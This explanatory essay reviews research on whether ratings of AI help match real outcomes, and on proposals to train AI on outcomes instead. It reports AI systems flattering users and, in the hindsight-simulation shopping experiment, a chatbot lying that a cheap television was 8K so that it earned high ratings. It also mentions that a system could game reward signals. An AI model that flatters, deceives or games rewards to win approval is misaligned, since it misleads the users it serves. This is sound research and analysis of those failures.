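Johnson suggests testing the theory by producing symmetrical brain states and finding out what they feel like. *A review of Principia Qualia* doubts that such correlations would tell us much without a broader theory of consciousness. Researchers would also have to rely on people's reports of how they felt. If a scanner indicated bliss in someone who said he was in agony, they would have good reason to doubt the scanner. A physical measure of pleasantness would need a track record like the thermoscope's before researchers could use it to correct people's accounts of how they feel.

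## Do people's ratings of AI help match what happens to them?

Several research groups have asked people to rate an AI system's help and also measured outcomes such as their mood, diet, exam marks or speed at work. Using a welfare measure to correct ratings requires both kinds of data. If the versions people rate higher also leave them better off, ratings are a reasonable substitute for outcomes. Otherwise, developers who train on ratings are improving something other than people's welfare.

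Most of these studies are randomised trials, in which chance decides who uses which system. Surveys of existing users are harder to interpret. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters. They found lower well-being among those who mainly wanted companionship. But people with few close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship, so a lack of close relationships may explain both the wish for companionship and the lower well-being.

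### Advice that people followed

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A representative sample of 2,302 people from the UK each talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies and interests. Everyone answered questionnaires before and straight after the chat, and about 95% returned to answer another two to three weeks later.

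At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobbies group, since GPT-4o also gives advice about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the chat, the problem group's score had worsened by 0.09 relative to the hobbies group's. Two to three weeks later, the gap had narrowed to 0.02, with a plausible range from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. Any lasting advantage over a chat about hobbies was therefore probably smaller than the initial decline.

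Following advice is a stronger form of approval than a five-star rating, because it takes effort. People were much more likely to follow personal advice than hobby advice, but it did no more for their well-being. When asked at the follow-up whether the advice had made them feel better, the two groups gave similar answers. People's opinions in hindsight therefore matched the well-being scores better than their willingness to act on the advice did.

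Approval and well-being did rise together in one comparison. Participants whose version of GPT-4o had their personal details and questionnaire answers followed its advice slightly more often than those whose version lacked this information (77.7% against 73.6%), and their well-being at the follow-up was slightly higher. They were still no better off than the hobbies group.

People who followed the advice also improved more than people who didn't. The same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies, so this difference is not good evidence that the advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

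*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) collected only ratings, and they gave a more favourable picture of GPT-4o than the UK trial did. People with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, compared replies to posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline, without knowing who had written each reply. They ranked GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5 above the top-voted human comment, and the gap widened when they ranked the replies by likely long-term benefit. Nobody checked what happened to anyone who took the advice. The UK trial is a reason to be wary of the raters' forecast, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because it compared the model's advice with a chat about hobbies rather than with a Reddit comment.

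### Warmth and memory

Some of the same researchers also studied repeated use in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). They had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model warmer or colder by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity or subtracting it. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and tried to build a relationship with the user, while the colder ones were formal and avoided these behaviours.

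After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. On average, they found the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, but not noticeably more helpful (a difference of 0.2). After a month, the two groups' emotional health was the same, and a small difference in social health could easily have been due to chance. The helpfulness ratings therefore matched the health results better than the ratings of engagement and likeability did.

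The two differences were both about zero, so their agreement is weak evidence that helpfulness ratings track outcomes. The trial also provided a better test by randomly assigning participants to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy debates. Those who discussed emotional topics liked the model slightly more but rated it 4.3 points less helpful, and their emotional health at the end was 0.06 standard deviations lower. The helpfulness ratings therefore matched the direction of the health difference, while the liking ratings did not. But the health difference was tiny, and people may have found the policy conversations more helpful because they contained more information.

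The ratings also changed over time. Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, when warmth is most appealing, and so overestimate how much people will like warmth later.

Participants who used the warm versions also felt sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. A company that judged its product by how eager people were to return would have counted these results as a success.

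Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations changed neither the ratings nor participants' health. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a later trial at Google DeepMind, looked at memory more closely. In it, 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered the previous days' conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire the participant had filled in, and a third had no personal information.

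Participants' usefulness ratings rose at about the same rate for all three versions over the week. Akbulut and colleagues didn't measure well-being, but they did ask participants how comfortable they felt seeking advice from other people. This comfort fell among users of the version with memory and users of the version with no personal information. It held up better among users of the questionnaire version, who ended the week clearly more comfortable asking experts than users of the version with no personal information were. The usefulness ratings didn't reflect this difference. It is unclear whether the difference matters, because comfort is an attitude, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone stopped asking friends or experts for advice.

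### Flattery

In Kirk's trial, warmth made the model more likeable without making it seem more helpful. Flattery can make a model seem more helpful as well as more likeable. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one that offered several perspectives, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

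People found the flattering chatbot more understanding and more helpful than the other two. They felt better after talking to it and more strongly intended to act on its advice. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social contacts than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They didn't spend less time with others, and the researchers found no difference in how well people felt others understood them or in intellectual humility.

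The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had labelled this measure exploratory in advance, so the finding needs replicating before anyone relies on it heavily. It is also unclear what the drop means. Participants felt almost as well understood by the flattering chatbot as by the people in their lives, and Ibrahim and colleagues think this raised participants' standards for their friends and families. The relationships may have stayed the same while expectations rose, which could still be a loss, though a different one from the relationships getting worse.

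People's ratings of flattery were more mixed when they were asked about particular kinds of help. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users rated the flattering chatbot much higher than the neutral one for emotional support and recognition of their strengths, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. A single question about which reply is more helpful combines all these kinds of help.

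When another 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to score flattery highly, even though most people who preferred the flattering chatbot didn't claim its advice was better.

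An earlier study found a similar mismatch between ratings and effects after only one conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that flattering AI left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it, yet they rated the flattering replies as higher quality. The study measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they later made peace. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one flattering conversation, compared with a neutral one, did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The harm may therefore be narrower than a generally worse attitude towards others.

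### Diet, code and exams

Some tasks have outcomes that are easier to check than well-being. In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) took a simple chatbot that sent people fixed messages about their food diaries and had a language model reword the messages to make them more varied and engaging. Twenty raters compared the two versions. They preferred the reworded message about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time.

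The researchers then gave 81 people one of three chatbots for seven weeks. One sent the original messages, one sent reworded messages, and one sent reworded messages and offered counselling about eating. The reworded messages were meant to keep people engaged, but users lost interest just as fast as with the originals. In the first week, the average user sent about 23 messages to the chatbot with the original wording and 24 to the one with the new wording. By the last week, both figures had fallen to about 10.

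The language model also didn't clearly improve participants' diet or mood. Of 18 comparisons between groups on calories and nutrients, one was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. But the trial had fewer than 30 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only large effects, and technical faults interrupted it. It suggests that people can prefer a chatbot's wording without benefiting greatly from it, but it is weaker evidence that the chatbot had no effect.

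The raters in that study never used the chatbot for their own diets, but a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests that people can also misjudge how much AI helps with their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

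These programmers had worked both with and without AI, yet they were wrong about whether it saved them time. They may have been right, though, that AI made the work easier or more pleasant. The slowdown may be out of date. In METR's 2026 follow-up, newer tools appeared to speed programmers up, but METR considered the data unreliable, partly because programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The earlier result still shows that experienced users can misjudge even the direction of an effect.

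*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) found a similar error among nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it. They did 17% worse than those students on a later exam taken without AI, but didn't think they had learned less. Another group used a tutoring version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help. These students did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI, but believed they had done better.

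The standard chatbot helped if a student's aim was to get the answer to tonight's homework, but it made things worse if she wanted to learn mathematics. A rating collected during practice would mainly reflect whether she got the answer, while the exam measures what she learned.

A model can do well on medical questions when tested alone, yet its users can still do poorly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that used its usual sources. The result doesn't compare outcomes with users' approval, but it shows a limit of judging an answer only by reading it. An expert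 or another model could correctly find that an answer contains the right medical knowledge, even if the patient fails to describe the right symptoms or pick out the right suggestion.

### When ratings and outcomes improved together

People's approval of AI help sometimes matches how much they benefit from it. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) recruited 254 adults who had been through a breakup. About half had a single 20-minute conversation with a chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rest only answered surveys. The chatbot looked for a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough", and helped the user test it against other explanations.

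A week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among those who used the chatbot and by 3.7 points among those who didn't, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. People in the chatbot group were also more willing to recommend the app, at 7.9 out of 10 compared with 5.8. The chatbot was meant to challenge beliefs, and some users found its directness uncomfortable, so its high approval did not depend on constant agreement.

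After about a month, the difference in distress had shrunk to 0.26 standard deviations. It shrank because the people who hadn't used the chatbot kept recovering and partly caught up, not because those who had used it relapsed, so the chatbot may mainly have made recovery faster. A third of the participants dropped out before the one-week survey, and the result could be too favourable if those who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave.

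The trial also provides one piece of evidence about individuals. Immediately after the session, the researchers asked people whether they had experienced a sudden insight. A week later, distress had fallen about 4 points more among those who said yes than among those who said no, even after allowing for which group they were in. Users' reports of their own experience, as distinct from ratings of the chatbot, therefore helped predict the later outcome.

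The second favourable trial tested Flourish, an app that offers students conversations with an AI coach and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students to receive the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive mood than those on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation. The app also had small benefits for loneliness, belonging and resilience, but no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it.

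When the researchers asked what using the app had been like, 58% of the students mentioned an improvement in their overall well-being. Those comments generally fit the survey results, but the students couldn't have known how much of the improvement the app had caused. Loneliness also fell over the term among students without the app, so a less lonely user could easily have given the app too much credit. Mindfulness stayed level among users but fell among the others, so a user who noticed no change would have had no reason to credit the app with preventing a decline.

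The breakup trial has the same difficulty. Distress fell for 68.5% of the people who never spoke to the chatbot. If they had spent 20 minutes with a useless one, many of them would probably have said a week later that it had helped. People who give their rating after the outcome have more information, but they still don't know what would have happened without the chatbot.

### The results side by side

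In the table, approval includes ratings, choices, beliefs about the benefit and willingness to act on advice.

| Trial | People and length | Approval | Outcome | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302; one chat, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | More people followed personal advice than hobby advice | No lasting difference in well-being | No for following advice, yes for opinions in hindsight |
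| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028; four weeks | Warm versions more engaging and likeable, but not more helpful | No difference in emotional or social health | Only for helpfulness |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992; five days | Usefulness rose equally for all versions | Comfort asking experts for advice differed between versions | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364; three weeks | Flattering chatbot seemed more helpful | Slightly lower satisfaction with social contact | No |
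| Cheng and colleagues | One conversation | Flattering replies seemed better | Less willingness to repair a conflict | No |
| Li and colleagues | 81; seven weeks | Separate raters preferred reworded messages | No consistent change in diet, mood or use | No |
| METR | 16 programmers; 246 tasks | Programmers thought AI saved 20% of their time | Tasks took 19% longer | No |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 students | Users of the standard chatbot didn't think they had learned less | Exam results 17% worse | No |
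| Menzel and colleagues | 254; one chat, follow-ups after a week and a month | More willing to recommend the app | Larger fall in distress | Yes |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486; six weeks | 58% mentioned better well-being | Small gains in mood and social well-being, none in depression, anxiety or stress | Partly |

Counting the rows would give a misleading rate of agreement, because researchers are more likely to run a trial of flattery, for example, if they already suspect that people enjoy it more than it benefits them. The trials show that ratings can fail in several settings, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

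### The choice of comparison

Both favourable trials compared a chatbot with no chatbot. Ratings and outcomes can easily agree in such a comparison, because attention, time spent reflecting and the expectation of benefit could all improve both. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of their method from the effect of simply having a responsive conversation, and they want to test it against an ordinary supportive chatbot next. Their users also saw their own distress scores in the app, while the control group didn't, which could have influenced the users' later answers.

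Luettgau and colleagues set a harder test by giving the control group a pleasant conversation with the same model. The breakup chatbot's advantage might have been smaller against a control like that. But the UK trial had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell from it whether personal advice was better than nothing.

Training with a reward model depends on the harder kind of comparison, between two replies that may both be better than no reply. The trials by Kirk, Akbulut and Ibrahim come closest to this because they compared versions of a chatbot on similar topics. In all three, at least one kind of rating did not reflect a difference in outcomes or was higher for a version that brought no measured benefit. But these trials tested differences in a chatbot's manner over days or weeks, whereas raters usually compare two individual replies.

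### Outcomes that people report themselves

In most of these trials, the same person supplied both the rating and the outcome. Someone who likes an app, or wants to please the researchers, may rate it highly and also report feeling better. Ratings and outcomes would then agree even if the app did nothing. This is a particular concern for the breakup and student trials, which relied entirely on what participants said about themselves. Exam marks and working times don't have this problem, and the trials that used them found some of the clearest disagreements between ratings and outcomes.

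Self-reports can still be the right measure of distress after a breakup, as they are for insomnia, but the questions have to suit the problem. The breakup questionnaire measured the distress that the chatbot was meant to relieve. The UK trial's combined score measured people's general state, which might hardly change if GPT-4o helped someone rewrite a CV or settle an argument with a sister. Its null result is strong evidence that GPT-4o didn't improve general well-being, but weaker evidence that it didn't help with particular problems.

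### Older models and short trials

The UK trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and the nutrition trial used a model small enough to run on modest hardware. Current models may give much better advice, but that wouldn't necessarily make ratings more accurate, because raters would still have to judge the advice before its effects appeared. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, raters preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on almost every quality, although GPT-5 does better on standard tests. Without data on outcomes, we can't tell whether they had noticed a real weakness in GPT-5 or preferred GPT-4o's style.

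Most of the trials were also short. Twenty minutes of advice may be too little to change a life, and three weeks may be too soon to tell whether a new career was a good idea. The timing of the last questionnaire can matter, as it did in an experiment that didn't involve ratings. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, with a drop about a tenth of a standard deviation larger than the one-day group's. At the end of the two weeks, the groups didn't differ in how competent or independent they felt. Two weeks later, the two-week group felt more competent and more independent than the one-day group.

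## Can an AI system be trained on outcomes instead of judgements?

If people's ratings can favour the wrong chatbot, a developer could try to reward outcomes instead. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They call the usual practice "human prejudgement", because an expert judges a proposal before anyone has tried it. They think this caps a system's performance, because it can't discover better strategies that its raters don't appreciate.

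The treatment for insomnia shows how this could happen. Telling a tired person to spend less time in bed sounds like bad advice, and a rater who didn't know the therapy might well mark it down. A system trained on such ratings would stop giving it. Training on ratings can still produce better answers than the raters could write, though, because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written themselves.

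Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. An earlier system, AlphaZero, found new strategies in chess and Go. But in these fields a program can check instantly, and with little computation, whether the system succeeded, which is rarely possible for what people ask an assistant to do.

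### Rewards from the environment

Silver and Sutton want to replace prejudgement with grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment after the system acts. A health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. A language tutor could use exam results, and a system for fighting global warming could use measured carbon dioxide levels.

Silver and Sutton also count some human reports as grounded, such as a user saying whether a cake was tasty, how tired exercise left him or how much his head hurts. They don't require a physical instrument for these because the user is reporting his own experience rather than giving a verdict.

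But a grounded reward doesn't necessarily anchor helpfulness. The proposed signals include likes, sales and profit. A like on a social media post is a real event that anyone can count, but it may not show whether the post helped the reader. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has also objected to the proposal because a system could learn to game such a signal.

Different users also need different rewards. Silver and Sutton suggest a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, a neural network selects measured signals that suit the user's goal and combines them into a reward, which the system tries to increase. If the user wants to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how the network selects and combines the signals.

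A simplified version with two signals shows what the upper level could correct. In the insomnia trial by Cudney and colleagues, tracked sleep time fell by 35 minutes (0.58 hours) and self-rated insomnia severity fell by 11.2 points. If the reward were only the change in tracked hours, the therapy would score −0.58. If patients said they were pleased with the therapy, and the upper level responded by adding 0.1 for each point of reduced severity, the therapy would score −0.58 + 1.12 = 0.54.

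This correction is only as good as the users' feedback. Feedback given right after a conversation is still a judgement, which flattery could make more favourable, whereas users who give it six weeks later have at least lived with the results. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, the proposal allows human feedback only if it reflects the consequences of an action. Silver and Sutton do describe "grounded human feedback" as one way to understand the top-level goal, but they don't say how long users should wait before giving it.

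### Rating with hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes hindsight simulation, a way to get feedback about consequences without waiting for them. A program called a world model simulates what would happen after a conversation, and the evaluator sees this simulated outcome before rating the assistant.

They start from the observation that a rater who has seen only a conversation has to predict its consequences, and that the assistant can influence the prediction. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

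$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

Here *z* is the user's state of mind after the conversation, *s* is the state of the world, and *EU*(*s*, *z*) is how well things turn out on average for a person in that state of mind in that world. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over possible worlds, which are drawn from the user's beliefs, *b*, for foresight value and from the world model, *P<sup>W</sup>*, for hindsight value. The world model has not seen the conversation.

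Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot's lie leaves him 95% sure that a cheap set has it. A suitable set is worth 1 to him and an unsuitable one −1. The foresight value of buying it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. The world model uses the product details, which show that the set isn't 8K, so the hindsight value is −1. The customer's belief still affects the hindsight value by determining what he buys, but it doesn't affect the estimate of what he gets. Lying can therefore raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value.

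### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the details of three products, and a customer with one firm requirement had to ask about them. The researchers scored each purchase by a rule they called "true utility":

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

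In one of their examples, the customer needs an 8K television and wants the cheapest one that qualifies.

| Purchase | Price | Resolution | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,860 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| Option B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| Option C | $1,438 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

Option B scores −1 if we make the natural assumption that an unlisted feature doesn't meet the requirement. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B was 8K, and he bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

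During training, the language model Llama-3.1-70B acted as the customer, the judge and the world model. It compared the service in two shops, either right after the conversations or after learning whether the product it had bought met the requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task, and also ran versions of the experiment with restaurants and online courses.

Training one chatbot, Llama-2-7B, on immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Customers would have been better off buying nothing. Training with hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18, which is a large improvement but still only slightly better than buying nothing. When the much smaller chatbot served as its own world model, true utility was 0.12.

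Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of another chatbot. Immediately afterwards, people rated the versions almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. But after buyers learned what they had bought, the average ratings were 2.65 for the immediate-feedback version and 3.71 for the hindsight version. True utility was −0.16 and 0.43 respectively, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 64% and 23%.

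### How true is "true utility"?

The researchers chose the rule for true utility. Under this rule, an unsuitable television scores the same at $1,010 as at $1,860, and a feature the customer would have enjoyed but didn't require adds nothing to the score. But within the game, raters can't change the score by approving of the chatbot, so it can be used to identify their mistakes. The researchers also assigned the human shoppers their requirements, so the score measured success at a set task rather than a gain in anyone's welfare.

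Another limitation is the use of models as evaluators. Liang and colleagues checked the model's judgements by having 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model chose the same shop as the majority every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, because a judge that matched the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of matching it in all ten.

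The world model's task was also easy. In the shop, it only needed to look up whether a product had a feature. To simulate the effect of sleep advice, it would have to predict how a person's sleep would change over several weeks. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate world model gives the assistant no incentive to mislead, because the model's errors don't depend on what the assistant says. That is an advantage over a rater whom the assistant can persuade. But a world model that wrongly predicted that less time in bed would harm everyone would still train the assistant to withhold good advice, and only real outcomes could reveal the error.

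Even accurate hindsight can miss facts that the user never learns. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model qualified, although a $770 one did too. The customer later learned that her dishwasher had adjustable racks, but not that she could have paid less. Under the researchers' rule, the purchase was worth 770/950, or 0.81 out of 1, but her feedback couldn't reflect the missing 0.19.

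### Waiting for real outcomes

Real outcomes take time. Liang and colleagues show that feedback becomes more accurate as the evaluator sees further ahead. If each period's reward lies between *r*<sub>min</sub> and *r*<sub>max</sub>, and a reward one period later counts for a fraction γ as much, then stopping after *N* periods can misstate the difference between two assistants by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

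Suppose each week's reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the total discounted reward over all future weeks is at most 10. The error could then be as large as 5.9 after four weeks, 0.6 after half a year and 0.04 after a year. Early feedback could therefore miss most of the total reward, although the actual error may be far smaller.

Training can't easily wait that long. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model for 10,400 steps. If each step had required a six-week wait for users to report on their sleep, training would have taken 1,200 years. Developers could instead collect many outcomes at once and train a reward model to predict them. But those outcomes would come from an older model's answers, and the predictions might be wrong for new kinds of answers. HealthGuru, the sleep chatbot that used a ring's sleep score as a reward, avoided most of the delay by choosing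 among a few activities and checking the score the next morning.

Outcomes are also noisy. In *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), 60 adults used a chatbot for four weeks to manage stress. For half of them, the chatbot could draw on smart ring data to inform its replies, though the data wasn't used as a reward. Perceived stress fell by 14.2% in that group and 3.6% in the other, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the rings were not randomly assigned. *MEM-STRESS* also notes that bodily and emotional signs of stress correspond only weakly, and the chatbot was instructed to prioritize people's own accounts when these differed from the ring's data.

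Collecting outcomes also intrudes on people's lives. The ring in that study supplied about 160 measurements per person per day for four weeks. A developer who wanted to know whether advice about debt or a marriage had worked would need information that many users would rather keep private. The users who agreed to share it might differ from the rest, and a system trained on their outcomes might serve the others less well.

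Attribution would be difficult even with complete data. If someone follows three of an assistant's suggestions and sleeps better, his sleep score doesn't show which of them helped, if any. Randomly assigning different advice to users can reveal which works better on average, but detecting a small difference takes a lot of users.

### How many people does it take?

Changes to AI products may have very small effects on broad measures of welfare. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey et al., 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people from seven large online platforms and several research institutions. It concludes that changing how a platform ranks posts typically alters well-being, polarization and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months.

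To compare two equal groups, a researcher can estimate the number of people needed in each one as

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Here *d* is the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a difference of 0.05, *n* is 15.7/0.0025, or about 6,300 people in each group.

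| True difference (standard deviations) | Where a difference of this size came up | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Distress one week after using the breakup chatbot | 32 |
| 0.26 | The same comparison after about a month | 230 |
| 0.05 | Upper end of typical effects of ranking changes | 6,300 |
| 0.025 | Half that effect | 25,100 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people required. Measuring the same people before and after can reduce that number. If the two measurements have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier one cuts the number to 36%, or about 2,300 people per group for a difference of 0.05. Dropouts increase the number required.

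A difference this small can still matter. On a life satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, 0.05 standard deviations is 0.1 points. At the British value of £13,000 per WELLBY, a 0.1-point improvement lasting a year would be worth £1,300 per person, or £1.3 billion for a million users. A developer whose trial is too small could therefore miss a valuable improvement or a costly harm.

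Outcome trials are also far more expensive than ratings. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) spent more than $400,000, or at least $43 per person, recruiting 9,386 people for the social media experiment in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. At that rate, recruiting two groups of 6,300 would cost more than half a million dollars. Anthropic's first batch of helpfulness data contained 44,000 comparisons between replies, and testing every pair this way would cost over $20 billion. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit participants for much less, but it would still have to persuade them to answer questions later.

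### Predicting later outcomes from early ones

Researchers can shorten the wait with a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome. Doctors use blood pressure this way because lowering it reduces the risk of a stroke years later. For sleep advice, insomnia severity after two weeks might stand in for severity after six months.

Researchers first use older data to estimate how the early measurement predicts the later outcome. Among earlier patients, for example, each point of improvement at two weeks might have gone with 0.6 points at six months. They then run a short trial of the new advice. If, after two weeks, the new advice has lowered severity by 3 points more than the old advice, they predict a difference of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 points at six months. They can also combine several early measurements, such as severity, daytime tiredness and whether people are still following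 the advice.

The prediction is reliable only if the early measurement captures every important way the advice affects the later outcome, and if the old relationship still holds. A sleeping pill might lower severity by 3 points at two weeks and leave the patient dependent on it at six months. The figure of 0.6 came from people who had changed their habits, so it would be badly wrong for that patient. In the breakup trial, a milder case, the chatbot's advantage fell by more than half between one week and one month.

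An early result can even point in the wrong direction. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which YouTube showed people fewer "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook found the reverse when it removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. They saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but were less active overall after two years. Both experiments measured use of the platform rather than welfare, which may be even harder to predict.

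### What recommender systems have tried

Recommender systems, the programs that choose posts and videos for people, are the nearest large-scale precedent for training assistants on outcomes. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks and comments, but many also ask a small sample of users whether a post was worth their time, then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at one workshop said they used such surveys. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation.

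Even weak predictions can improve what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. These surveys are closer to outcomes than an outside rater's verdict, because the person answering has seen the post in their own feed. But for a post about vaccines or dieting, the effects that matter come after the survey.

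Platforms have had much less success improving broad welfare. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a large change meant to favour "meaningful social interactions", and found no difference in well-being between people who had the change and people who had gone without it for six months. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being. One platform at the workshop concluded that "a narrow scope works". For example, a company can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers much more easily than it can make teenagers happier.

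In a more ambitious test of outcomes, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 American presidential election. They compared each platform's normal ranking with five alternatives, most meant to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. One alternative, for example, moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from trustworthy outlets. Most of the alternatives used language-model classifiers to judge posts, and none was trained on the outcomes. The researchers then measured what happened to people over up to six months.

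The five methods together reduced an index of political hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes, so one statistically significant result could easily be chance, but this one agrees with earlier work. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment that changed the X feeds of 1,256 Americans, and Stray and colleagues give its effect as 2.1 points.

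They found no effect on general well-being. Users' reported experience on the platforms worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 but worsened reported experience by 0.068. A platform that relied only on reported experience would have rejected that method, even though it was one of the two with a clear effect on hostility.

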